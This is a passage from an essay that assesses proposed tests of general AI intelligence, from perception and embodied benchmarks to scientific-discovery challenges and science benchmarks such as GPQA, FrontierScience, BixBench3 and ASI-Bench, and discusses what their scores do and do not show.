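| Locating the joints of a human body | 75.2 | – | 83.6 |
| Outlining moving objects in video | 84.5 | – | 91.0 |
| Identifying cells in microscope images | 23.8 | 82.0 | 57.1 |

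The human figures come from the original benchmarks, which tested different groups of people, so small gaps mean little. The overall pattern still fits Moravec's paradox fairly well. Astra is well ahead of people on mathematics, which they find hard, and well behind them on plain recognition. But it has caught up on reading and some kinds of spatial reasoning, so "perception" is too broad a description of its weakness.

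The newest figures are less favourable. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) collected 2,876 questions and kept only those that three people had each answered correctly. Astra scored highest of eight models, both overall (65.6%) and on counting (27.5%). In one question, the letters in a comic-book speech bubble spell "cirto", but an earlier run of Astra read them three times as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", apparently reporting a plausible word instead of the letters shown.

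These numbers can overstate a model's accuracy on a single try, because it gets credit if any one of three tries is right. Astra would score about 66% if it had a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on each try (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66). It would also score 66% if it always answered 66% of the questions correctly and never the rest. Its accuracy on a single try is therefore somewhere between 30% and 66%. For people, a question counted only if three out of three answers were correct.

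Su and colleagues also removed questions that were easy for models, which explains part of the gap between 27.5% on counting here and 82.7% in the table above. Selecting questions this way is useful for finding weaknesses, but the overall score doesn't show how often the model misreads ordinary pictures. Similarly, people would score low on a set of optical illusions chosen to fool nearly everyone and no machine, but that would not make them unintelligent.

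### Tests that require a body

All of these tests use still images or recordings, which the system cannot change. Brooks's argument implies that tests should give the system a body, real or simulated, and let its actions change what it sees next.

In 2023 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and a large group of colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", which compares an artificial animal with a living one of the same kind. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Like Moravec, they argue that animals share abilities that evolution has refined for more than 500 million years and that language and games leave out. The proposal is more a research programme than a benchmark, since it has no fixed set of tasks. A pass would also mean much more if the same system could manage other animals' tasks, because an engineer could build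 a machine that only builds dams.

The Animal-AI contest of 2019 is closer to a usable benchmark. An agent sees a small simulated arena through its own camera and earns rewards by reaching food. The organisers adapted the tasks from experiments on animals. In some, the agent has to remember where food went after it rolled out of sight. In others, it has to walk around a transparent barrier instead of pushing against it. Competitors could practise with the same walls, ramps and food but did not see the tests, which made it harder to prepare a separate trick for each one. Animal researchers have had to guard against tricks since Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

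Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later gave some of these tasks to 52 children aged 6 to 10. The children and the contest's programs did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children did better than the programs at taking detours and keeping track of hidden objects. Both groups did badly when they needed a tool. A single total score would have hidden these differences. The programs are now several years old, so their scores show little about current systems.

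In the test people quote most often, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot enters a house it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the kitchen, the coffee, a mug and the water, and work out how to use an unfamiliar coffee machine. Anyone can judge the result, and nobody can leak the answers because the tester can pick a new house on the day.

The test's weak point is that the chore is always the same. A company could train a robot on thousands of kitchens until it made coffee in nearly all of them, and the robot might still be unable to change a light bulb. In the first section's terms, that training would raise the share of narrow systems that pass. Testers could fix this by choosing the chore, as well as the house, at the last minute.

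In late 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot making espresso drinks on a professional machine. The robot had trained for that task, so the demonstration doesn't show that it could find the coffee in a stranger's cupboard. Rasheed and colleagues (2026) report results from tests in simulated, unfamiliar rooms. The model gets only the view from the simulated robot's camera, with no map, and has to come within a metre of an object such as a pillow. Astra succeeded in 78% of attempts and the next-best model in 70%. There is no human score for comparison. The robot moves by simple commands and doesn't have to pick anything up, so the test leaves out the object handling that makes coffee-making difficult.

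### Does a general system need eyes and hands?

A high score on one visual task proves little about general intelligence. The programs that lead on joints, video and cells in the table above can do almost nothing else. Acting in the real world isn't proof either. Roomba vacuum cleaners, made by iRobot, the company Brooks co-founded, find their way around people's homes every day, but they aren't generally intelligent.

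Defenders of perception tests are partly right to emphasize breadth, since no specialist could attempt all 34 abilities and Astra attempted every one. But a developer who knows the tasks in advance can combine many specialists behind a single interface. Astra used a separate OpenAI image generator for the tasks that involved drawing or editing images. The hidden tests of the Animal-AI contest are therefore a better example to follow than a long list of published tests.

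A more basic objection is that general intelligence doesn't require sight or movement. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later earned a degree and wrote a dozen books. Stephen Hawking did much of his work in physics when he could barely move. Keller would have scored zero on BabyVision, so failing it doesn't by itself rule out general intelligence.

Supporters of embodied tests can reasonably reply that Keller received no images at all and learned about her surroundings by touch, correcting herself when she was wrong. A fair test would therefore use whatever senses the system has. A model that is given a picture of a maze and traces a path through a hedge has the information and fails to use it, unlike a person who cannot see the maze.

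This reply supports keeping the tests but weakens the case for a body. Keller shared with sighted people the ability to explore, notice a mistake and try something else. An agent that works entirely in software can show the same ability, for example when it runs a program, reads the error message and fixes the fault. A kitchen is still useful because it is full of details that no test designer planned, but so are many other places.

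Visual tests are more directly relevant to whether a system can do a particular job. Zhang and colleagues cite research on chest X-rays in which radiologists had never looked directly at about 30% of the nodules they missed. A system that can't search a picture thoroughly is unfit to read X-rays alone, whether or not it is generally intelligent.

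## Why might scientific research be a better test, and what is said against it?

Several researchers think science would be a better test of general intelligence than conversation or vision, because research combines many of the abilities that earlier tests examined one at a time. A biologist reads papers, argues with colleagues, looks down a microscope, handles equipment and works out why an experiment failed. These researchers also argue that the answers are new, so a system cannot have memorised them, and that the results are useful regardless of what they show about the machine.

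### Judges who know the subject

Edward Feigenbaum spent decades building expert systems, programs that rival human specialists in one narrow field. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), he objected that the judge in a Turing test has to assess many kinds of ability with a single verdict. A machine would fail if it matched Einstein at inventing physical theories but was poor at ordinary conversation. Feigenbaum thought the test mainly measures breadth, the range of human life that a machine knows about. He wanted to measure the quality of reasoning instead, which he described as what sets Einstein apart from the rest of us.

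In his version, the organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the machine plays against a member of the US National Academies, which elect leading researchers. The judge, another member from the same field, questions both players without knowing which is the machine, sets them problems and asks for explanations and theories. The players may write in the jargon of the field, so that weak everyday language does not count against the machine. The machine succeeds if the judge in at least one of the three fields can't reliably identify it.

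Unlike most of Jones and Bergen's judges, expert judges would probably not spend the time on small talk. But the machine still has to imitate a person, and Feigenbaum saw a paradox in that. A machine much better than the best scientists would be easy to spot, because it would offer sound theories that no human had thought of. To pass, it would have to hide its ability, as Turing's machine did.

Feigenbaum chose quality over breadth partly because he thought it would be easier to achieve. In his view, computer scientists understood reasoning much better than they understood how to give a machine broad knowledge. Because his test does not measure breadth, passing it in one field is weak evidence of generality.

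### From imitation to discovery

In *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond*, the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano (2016) proposed building an AI system that makes biomedical discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, which would test it by its results instead of an interview. He argued that human cognitive limits keep discovery at the level of a cottage industry. *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) widened the goal to major scientific discoveries in general and set 2050 as the target date.

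The challenge has two parts. First, the system must do research with a high degree of autonomy and produce discoveries at scale. Second, it must choose its own topics sensibly and explain its methods, their value and their social implications. Kitano uses the prize to indicate the level of discovery he has in mind, but one lucky find would not be enough, because he wants a continuous flow of discoveries.

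Kitano kept some role for imitation. He suggested that people could regard the challenge as practically met once the Nobel committee had to worry about mistaking a machine for a person. He mentioned Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, whose work people took seriously although nobody had met him. But he also thought machines might do science quite differently from us.

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King (2026), whose group built the first robot scientists, argues that imitation is unnecessary and that the challenge has a stronger criterion than the Turing test because a discovery has to survive experiment, observation, replication or formal proof. He sums this up as "nature is honest". Nature can be hard to understand and measurements can be noisy, but the physical world isn't trying to mislead anyone, unlike an opponent in business or war.

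Scientific research has an advantage over conversation as a test because it can be scored on results that don't depend on writing style, such as the yield of a chemical reaction. In conversation, the right persona can raise a score.

A peer reviewer's approval also shows only that a paper looks sound. In March 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported in *Nature* that its "AI scientist" had written a paper that passed the first round of peer review for a leading AI conference. More than two-thirds of the human-written papers passed that round too, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* (October 2026). King wants someone to repeat the experiment or check the proof, and he does not accept a review by another language model as a substitute.

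Experimental results can be hard to interpret, though. When a result contradicts a prediction, the hypothesis may be wrong, or the sample may be contaminated or the instrument faulty. Repeating an experiment can also give a different answer. King and his colleagues used a robot to check claims from published cancer research with two teams and two sets of breast-cancer cells. They found significant evidence of repeatability for 43 claims, but evidence of reproducibility or robustness under changed conditions for only 22.

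People also still have to judge whether a discovery is new and whether it matters. King's own criteria for the Nobel Turing Challenge leave significance partly to independent experts. But using science as the test largely removes the need for judges to decide one important question, whether the claim is true.

### What a scientist has to be able to do

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a fertiliser works. If she grows the treated plants in one type of soil and the untreated ones in another, she can't tell whether the fertiliser or the soil made the difference. She has to notice this problem, plan a fairer comparison and decide how many plants she can afford. When a fertiliser seems to work, she has to choose between using it and spending more money to find a better one.

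Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited resources, and AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. He thinks "human-level performance" is a poor criterion because there are too many ways to measure it. An artificial scientist must set priorities, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance exploring (gaining knowledge) with exploiting (using it). It would have to do classification, planning and learning from rewards, which AI researchers usually treat as separate problems.

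An experiment's usefulness can be defined quite precisely. Suppose two hypotheses seem equally likely. If a positive result is 90% likely under both, it doesn't help the scientist decide which is right. If it is 90% likely under one and 10% likely under the other, a positive result raises the probability of the first from 50% to 90%. King wants AI scientists to look for experiments of the second kind.

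Bennett's definition supports testing adaptability more than it supports testing research. He counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus others. A human scientist can also cook dinner, find her way around a new city and comfort a friend, so a machine that could only do research would not count as more adaptable than she is, however good its research was. Taken strictly, the definition also leaves many systems impossible to rank. If a machine can do a thousand tasks that a scientist can't, but fails one that she can do, neither is more adaptable than the other.

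In Bennett's definition, the scientist is the standard for how widely a system should adapt. Whether research is also a good test depends on how much of that adaptability a system needs to succeed at it.

### Is science easier than everyday life?

King argues that science suits AI because it is abstract, like chess and Go, and its problems are restricted in scope. AI systems have traditionally struggled to work out which parts of their knowledge matter in a given situation, which the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden called the "Cabbages and Kings" problem. A system that studies one enzyme needs to understand the scientific context, but it can ignore unrelated subjects such as vegetables and politics.

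King presents this as good news for automating science, but it is also a reason not to use science as a test of general intelligence. If scientific problems are as clearly bounded as chess, machines may solve them without the common sense that people need to look after a toddler. That would be another example of Moravec's paradox.

However, only part of research resembles chess. Kitano lists three differences between science and games. The number of possible hypotheses has no obvious limit, whereas even Go, with about 10^170 positions, is finite. Scientific data and descriptions are often inaccurate, while the position on a Go board is always known exactly. And checking a hypothesis may require a slow, expensive experiment.

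Much of the practical work isn't abstract either. King quotes a laboratory instruction to inoculate a few millilitres of liquid with yeast and incubate it "with shaking overnight". It doesn't specify how much yeast to use or how fast to shake the liquid, and "overnight" could mean 12 hours or 24. These choices can change the result, and an experienced technician makes them from habit.

The discovery of conducting polymers, plastics that carry electricity, also involved something like everyday alertness. An intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used far too high a concentration of a chemical, and a thin film formed. Shirakawa noticed that the accident was interesting and followed it up, and his later work with Alan MacDiarmid and Alan Heeger led to the conducting material. Kitano reasonably describes the accident as a random step in a search, but most failed experiments are thrown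 away, and someone had to see that this one was worth keeping.

A research test becomes more like a game as its designers do more of the research themselves. If they choose the question, clean the data and list the permitted experiments, they remove many of the difficulties that made research seem a good test. The remaining problem can still be hard, but a narrow solution becomes more likely.

### Narrow machines that made discoveries

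Narrow systems have been making discoveries for about 50 years. The table gives four examples, based on descriptions by Feigenbaum, Kitano and King.

| System | What it achieved | Experiments | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-DENDRAL (1976) | New rules for how one family of organic molecules breaks up in a mass spectrometer | None; it learned from existing data | One kind of chemical analysis |
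| Adam (2009) | New findings about yeast genes | Chose and ran its own | Growth experiments on yeast |
| Eve (2015) | Identified a compound developed against cancer as a possible malaria drug | Chose and ran its own | Preset tests and fixed targets |
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins | None | One prediction task |

AlphaFold is the best-known example. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. Predicting it was a famous unsolved problem in biology, and the work earned DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024.

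AlphaFold's success also shows that a program can give new answers without being general. Biologists test such programs in CASP, a long-running contest to predict protein structures that are not yet public, which largely rules out memorised answers. But AlphaFold 2 can't form a hypothesis, plan an experiment or do anything outside its field. People chose the problem, the training data and the measure of success.

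One could defend the test by requiring the machine to do the research itself, since AlphaFold was only a tool, but a narrow machine can also make a new, experimentally confirmed discovery largely by itself. Adam stored knowledge about yeast in logical form, proposed hypotheses about what particular genes do, chose experiments to tell the hypotheses apart, ran them with laboratory robots and revised its hypotheses in light of the results. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through such a cycle. Yet it could choose only growth experiments of one type.

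Researchers also often disagree about how much a machine did by itself. In *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort scientific AI into four levels, from specialised prediction tools to systems that invent new methods and theories. They suggest a Nobel-worthy discovery as a possible benchmark for the top level. They place Robin, which proposed a new use for an existing drug, on the third level, for systems that carry out the whole cycle of discovery with minimal human help. King counts Robin as only partly automated, because it can't run its own physical experiments.

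King's remedy is to keep a complete record of what people contributed, since refilling a bottle of chemicals does not affect the result in the way that supplying the key idea does. A Nobel Prize is a poor guide to how much people did. AlphaFold contributed to one, although it fits the description of Wei and colleagues' lowest level, at which people set the task and interpret the results.

### Knowledge and search instead of adaptability

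A system can also succeed at research because it knows a great deal. Feigenbaum considered the importance of knowledge the main lesson of expert systems. He wrote that if he fell seriously ill, he would want his colleagues to rush him to Stanford's medical school rather than its mathematics department, although the mathematicians were some of the most powerful reasoners in the world. The doctors would need only simple reasoning because they knew medicine.

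This creates a problem for his test. He designed it to measure the quality of reasoning, but he expected a machine that did very well on it to succeed largely because it knew the field. The expert questioning it might not be able to tell whether its answers came from reasoning or from knowledge.

Extensive reading can even lead to new ideas. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked fish oil to blood thickness, while others linked blood thickness to Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers turn cold and numb. Nobody had published a direct link between fish oil and the syndrome, so he proposed one. A program that has read every medical paper could find many such connections. King accepts that combining known facts can be creative, and asks whether the system's contribution changed what people could predict, explain or do. That is a sensible test of a discovery's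 value but a weaker test of adaptability, because the program may only have compared what it had read.

Bennett illustrates adaptability with two people who watch someone fix a table three times. Afterwards both can fix tables perfectly, but only the one who learns more from each example can also fix something else, such as a chair. Counting repaired tables would not show this difference. Similarly, two systems may make equally good discoveries even though one needed far more data and would fail on a slightly different problem.

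Search on a huge scale is the other alternative to adaptability, and Kitano openly recommends it. Human scientists look for hypotheses that seem important, whereas his machines would generate and check as many as possible, important or not, because he expects some to lead to major discoveries. He anticipates that critics will call this brute force and replies that experts once said the same about chess, before Deep Blue and AlphaGo. The reply supports his view that search can work, but it also implies that a Nobel-level discovery could be as uninformative about general intelligence as Deep Blue's victory was.

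This objection is weaker for science than for games, because nobody can search an endless list of hypotheses and something has to decide where to look. In Kitano's plan, people make the first decision by restricting the machines to hypotheses about how molecules interact. A machine that chose a promising area without this help would show more than speed.

The time and money needed to check an answer also matter. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof quickly and cheaply, so a system can make a huge number of failed attempts. If every check takes a month in a laboratory, a system that guesses at random won't get far. Large-scale search is therefore a more plausible explanation for success in mathematics or programming than in experimental biology.

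King suggests comparing the number of experiments a system needs with the numbers that people, simple algorithms and random choice need. This would expose a system that succeeds only by trying everything. It wouldn't prove generality, since special-purpose programs can also need very few experiments. For example, BATCHIE, a statistical method designed only for choosing combinations of drugs to test, made useful predictions about 206 drugs and 16 types of cell after about 4% of the possible experiments.

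### What a failure would show

Most people have never made a scientific discovery, yet they are generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues made this point when they refused to require machines to make revolutionary discoveries. Success at research could be good evidence of general intelligence, but failure is very weak evidence against it.

Making a significant discovery can be strong evidence that a system is general, while failing to make one is only weak evidence that it is narrow. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of 10,000 systems are general and the rest are narrow, and that 5% of the general systems and 0.1% of the narrow ones can make a significant discovery. Then 50 general systems and 9 narrow ones pass, so a system that passes has about an 85% chance of being general. Of the 9,941 systems that fail, 950 are general, so a failure lowers the chance from 10% to only about 9.6%.

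The example also shows that passing a very difficult test isn't necessarily strong evidence of generality. Suppose that 1% of the narrow systems pass instead of 0.1%. Then 90 of the 140 systems that pass are narrow, and the chance that a passing system is general falls to about 36%. Because so few general systems can pass, even a small number of successful specialists makes passing much weaker evidence. Specialists like those in the table above have been passing such tests since 1976.

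Defenders of research tests can reply that many people make no discoveries because they never studied science or had a laboratory, not because they lack the ability. A machine can have the training, the literature and the equipment, so its failure is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. But many trained scientists never discover anything important either, often because they work on hard problems or have bad luck. The result also depends on whether the machine has to match a Nobel laureate, an ordinary researcher or a science student. Failure is least informative when the standard is an outstanding scientist, which is the usual choice.

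Smaller research tasks would make failure more informative. Feigenbaum suggested measuring a machine's progress at the level of a college degree, then a master's degree and then a doctorate. If a machine had the necessary background, failing to plan a simple controlled experiment would be much stronger evidence against generality than failing to cure cancer. But it would also be easier to prepare a narrow system for smaller tasks, so success on them would be weaker evidence of generality.

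### Does success in one field carry over?

Feigenbaum's machine needs to fool only one of three judges, so it could be an outstanding molecular biologist and know no astrophysics. A human biologist may not know any either, but she could have learned it. We can't assume the same of a machine, as with Chollet's example of chess.

King therefore makes generality a separate requirement and wants evaluators to test it directly, by moving a system to new instruments, materials, organisms, kinds of measurement, laboratories and scientific fields and seeing what still works. The system should need little extra engineering after each move. A laboratory robot that needs months of expert programming for every new type of experiment may be valuable, but King wouldn't call it a general AI scientist.

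King also distinguishes between shallow and deep transfer. A program that finds the best temperature for one chemical reaction and then for another has reused its method on new numbers. A system that recognised that the second reaction needed a different kind of explanation, and changed its approach, would provide much better evidence. King adds that one striking demonstration should not be enough to declare the Nobel Turing Challenge met.

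His proposal answers much of the objection, but each move needs equipment, materials and experts who can check the new results. Evaluators also have to keep the destination secret, or developers will prepare for it. A system could pass every such test and still be helpless outside science, so tests of transfer between laboratories can't replace tests of everyday ability.

With transfer tests, the importance of a discovery also matters less. An important discovery by a system that works in only one field is weak evidence of generality, and a fairly modest result in an unfamiliar field, after a short period of preparation, may be stronger evidence.

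### Why AI companies favour science

AI companies have their own reasons for choosing research. The Economist notes that their involvement in science is unusual. They sell their services to accountants and newspapers without doing accounting or publishing newspapers, but in science they also do the work themselves.

The companies pursue science partly for the reasons they give. Hassabis told The Economist that he wanted to understand the universe. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company "genuinely" cares about science and that many of its researchers were scientists or mathematicians before they joined. Discoveries also bring good publicity. OpenAI published solutions to more than 300 open mathematical questions in one day in autumn 2026, and in September Anthropic announced a possible successor to the gene-editing method CRISPR.

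Scientific research can also be profitable. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off that Hassabis founded, has 17 potential medicines under development and has built its own successor to AlphaFold 3. Useful results are worth having even if the system that produces them is narrow, and people can check that they matter. But the same rewards encourage companies to build excellent specialized systems, which makes a discovery weaker evidence of generality.

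The Economist thinks AI companies are probably pursuing science mainly because it is the best way to improve their models. Early language models could be tested with school science quizzes, but the best models now answer postgraduate questions, and the companies are running out of harder ones. Unsolved problems provide a fresh supply. In mathematics, they also suit a common training method, in which companies give a model tasks with objectively correct answers and reward it for getting them right. Some people suspect that OpenAI's mathematical results were a by-product of such training.

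Using the same problems for both training and testing is convenient, but it weakens the evidence. A company that trains a model on thousands of mathematical proofs should expect it to get better at proofs. If the company then announces a new proof, the result is real, but it comes from the area in which the model was trained most heavily. The company might also try 50 open problems and announce only the one it solved, so readers would not know the failure rate. King's requirement to record the question, the system and the human contribution before anyone knows the result would largely remove this bias, as long as the company had to publish its failures too.

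Training of this kind could make models more "jagged", the industry's term for being superhuman at some things while making laughable mistakes in others. Mark Chen is betting against this, because OpenAI expects that the best way to build a model for any one task is to build one that can handle them all. If he is right, general systems will gradually beat specialised ones at science, and a discovery will become better evidence of general intelligence than it is now. DeepMind's record with specialised models is evidence against this view, although its newer "co-scientist" uses several copies of its general-purpose Gemini model. The Economist also reports preliminary research in which training a general language model on questions about protein folding improved its reasoning in other areas.

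## How do AI systems do on research tasks whose answers are known?

Most science benchmarks are retrospective tests, meaning that the people who set them already know the answers. They range from exam questions, which involve very little of what real research does, to simulated worlds where the system has to choose its own experiments.

### Exam questions

GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search would not solve them. People with doctorates in other fields scored about 34% even when they could search freely, and specialists scored 65% to 74% (Abram, 2026, *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*). GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out in November 2023. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92% (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *FrontierScience*).

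GPT-5.2 beat specialists in three sciences, which no single specialist could do, so its breadth of knowledge is impressive. But someone else had already decided which questions were worth asking and included the right answer among the options, which is more help than scientists usually get.

Scores rose even faster in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest set of problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. They are research-level problems with definite answers that a program can check. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

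The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The rise is far too large for the correction to explain, but a system that correctly solved a problem with a wrong answer key would have lost the point. Experts made many mistakes in writing the test, even though answers in mathematics are either right or wrong.

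### Parts of a research project

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI built FrontierScience because models were scoring close to the maximum on older science tests. One part has olympiad-style problems with short answers, and the other has problems that a doctoral researcher might have to solve during a project, each meant to take at least three to five hours. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the first part and 25% on the second.

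Research problems rarely have one-line answers, so examiners grade answers with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, each worth some points. One problem concerns phthalocyanines, which are ring-shaped dye molecules, and the effects of altering particular nitrogen atoms in the ring. An answer earns one point if it explains that the traditional method builds the whole ring in one step, which gives chemists little control over those atoms. It earns half a point if it mentions the method's limits without that explanation, and nothing if it gets them wrong. Other items cover the molecule's colour, its electrical behaviour and how it reacts. An answer succeeds if it earns at least seven of the 10 points.

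A score of 25% therefore means that a quarter of the answers reached seven points, not that the model earned a quarter of the points. A model that earned six points on every problem would score zero, and one more point on each would raise its score to 100%.

Another model, GPT-5, does the marking. Wang and colleagues found that its marks did not differ meaningfully from those of people using the same rubric. But this shows only that GPT-5 applied the rubric correctly. A rubric lists what its author expected to see, so a chemist who explained the same facts differently could still lose points.

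The research part has only 60 public problems, so even if they were a random sample, luck in choosing them could move a score of 25% by up to about 11 points either way. The sample isn't random, because Wang and colleagues discarded or rewrote problems on which OpenAI's own models did well, so those models score lower than they would on ordinary research problems. There is also no human baseline, so nobody knows whether a good chemist from a neighbouring field would reach seven points. Wang and colleagues point out that a baseline would require specialists in each narrow subject.

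LifeSciBench has 750 tasks, so luck in the choice of tasks matters much less. The tasks cover seven kinds of work in biology and drug development, and 173 scientists contributed to them, according to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench*. The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, or about 25 per task. The best of the first five models tested, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1% of the tasks, and all five failed the same 171 tasks.

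OpenAI introduced MedChemBench in November 2026. Its 99 problems, drawn from published papers and patents, are about choosing which molecules to make and test in the search for a drug. In one, the model sees earlier results on molecules that block PRMT5, a protein studied in cancer research. It has to predict how strongly three related molecules block the protein in cells, how easily they cross a cell barrier and how fast liver enzymes break them down. In the later experiments, which the model does not see, one molecule blocked PRMT5 at a lower concentration than another but did worse on the other two measures. Predictions earn more credit the closer they come to the measured values.

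OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the credit and GPT-6 Astra 83.3%. GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for drawing molecules correctly but only about half the credit for choosing molecules and predicting their properties. Since its overall score was still 83.3%, choosing and predicting can account for at most about a third of the total credit. The overall score is a poor measure of how well the models make the decisions that drug chemists find hardest.

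OpenAI also concedes that its models may have seen the papers in training, in which case Astra could be worse at predicting new results than its score suggests. Memory is unlikely to explain the whole score, though, since a model that remembered the published values should have earned more than half the credit for them.

### Planning a synthesis and reading a spectrum

Most of the scores above cover a broad area, such as research problems from three sciences. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides its test more finely. Experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics each named about ten situations that come up in real projects, and the team wrote or collected 1,125 questions about them.

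GPT-5 scored 0.85 on planning chemical syntheses, which means working backwards from a target molecule to ingredients chemists could make it from. It scored 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra, which record how atomic nuclei respond in a strong magnetic field. Both are ordinary tasks that an organic chemist may do in the same afternoon. The individual scores are rough because there were fewer than 30 questions per task on average, but a gap of 62 points is too large to be due to chance.

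This gap shows that a score for "chemistry" is a poor guide to what a system can do in a particular laboratory. It does not prove that the two tasks draw on separate abilities, because the NMR questions may just be harder. In chemistry and physics, the four strongest models tended to do well or badly on the same situations, which fits this explanation. Chemists' scores on the same questions would help settle the matter.

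Song and colleagues also tested models on whole projects, in which the models proposed an idea, received results from a simulation or an experiment, and revised the idea. Some models made useful progress even though they had scored low on the related questions, because feedback let them recover from mistakes that would have lost them the point in a quiz. A low score on questions about parts of a project is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model can't do the whole project.

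### Workflows and replications

Research also requires connecting the parts. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tried to measure this in *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), which defines "scientific general intelligence" as the ability to complete the whole cycle of inquiry as independently and flexibly as a human scientist. Its benchmark, SGI-Bench, has over 1,000 tasks that cover reviewing literature, generating ideas, planning and running experiments, and interpreting results. The best system scored about 30 out of 100. Models often wrote code that ran but gave wrong results, and their laboratory plans left out steps or put them in the wrong order.

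SGI-Bench tests the stages of research separately, so it measures less than its definition covers. A system could pass every stage and still be unable to notice, halfway through an experiment, that the original question was bad.

A comparison between systems can also go wrong if one has better access to papers or a larger budget. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, therefore gave agents the same tools for searching scientific papers, excluded papers published after a set date and recorded what each run cost. Their 11 benchmarks contain more than 2,400 problems. They tested 57 agents and concluded that AI was far from solving research assistance. Because those agents are from 2025, the controls are now more interesting than that conclusion.

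Replication tests use published studies as the answer key. In PaperBench, an agent must write the code for 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and run the experiments. Rubrics written with the papers' authors split the work into 8,316 small tasks. The best agent at launch, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, while people with doctoral-level training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours. The agent therefore scored about half as high as trained people, a better result than 21% would suggest without the human baseline.

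Published papers leave out routine steps and unspoken assumptions, so an agent can't copy a replication straight from the text. Abram considers this an advantage, because information that isn't on the internet can't leak from it. He also describes two weaknesses of replication tasks. An agent that corrects an error in a paper will get a different result and lose points, and an agent that knows a paper's conclusion can invent a convincing series of steps that leads to it.

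BixBench3 is a newer test of this kind in computational biology. Each of its 20 tasks comes from a published study. The agent receives the study's raw data, 67 gigabytes on average, along with a research goal and a general plan. It has to build the analysis itself and hand in several results, such as a table of genes that are more active in one group of cells than another. A program compares each result with the published one. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) reports that an average attempt in the first round of tests took 6.8 hours and cost $43.

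GPT-5.6 Sol led that first round, in August 2026, with a score of 0.48. By the end of November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the leaderboard of Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) with 0.523, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 0.515. The best agents thus reproduce about half of the results.

In the first round, the models scored 0.30 on average on results that came directly from the raw data and 0.24 on results that needed at least three stages of analysis. The second score would probably have been much lower if mistakes had accumulated steadily from stage to stage. The agents seem to have lost most of their points at the beginning, when they had to process a huge file correctly.

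The program that grades BixBench3 accepts only the published result. Koch notes that a different but equally sound analysis could produce different numbers and fail, so each task has to specify the methods. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent carries out someone else's plan, not whether it could have come up with that plan.

### Taking the instructions away

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed *ASI-Bench* to measure this missing part. They wrote 60 research projects in 11 fields, from mathematics to robotics, and gave the agents four versions of each project with different amounts of help. In one project, the agent has to predict how a physical system will change over time. The first version gives the equation that governs the system and a procedure for solving it. The second gives only the type of equation and suitable methods. The third gives only the observations, the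 goal and the required output. The fourth adds irrelevant information to the third. The data and the marking are the same in all four versions.

| System | Full procedure | Method only | Goal and data only | Goal and data, with distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 systems | 50.9 | 29.1 | 26.6 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest setting | 71.8 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 50.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.3 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 42.4 |

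Most of the loss occurs between the first two columns of scores. Knowing which method to use helped the systems surprisingly little, because they could not turn a method into a series of working steps. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did equally well with full instructions but differed by about 11 points without them, so a benchmark that always supplied the procedure would have shown no difference between them. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because Opus 5 ran only once, and repeated runs of the same system often vary by several points.

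Every project in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark is computer work on data the agent has already received, so the range of fields, which they say tests general intelligence, is narrower than it looks. A system that writes good analysis code could do well in both astronomy and medicine without being able to run a laboratory in either field. The drop in scores when the instructions are removed is more relevant to general intelligence than the number of fields, because it shows how much of the success came from the person who wrote the instructions.

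### Worlds with invented laws

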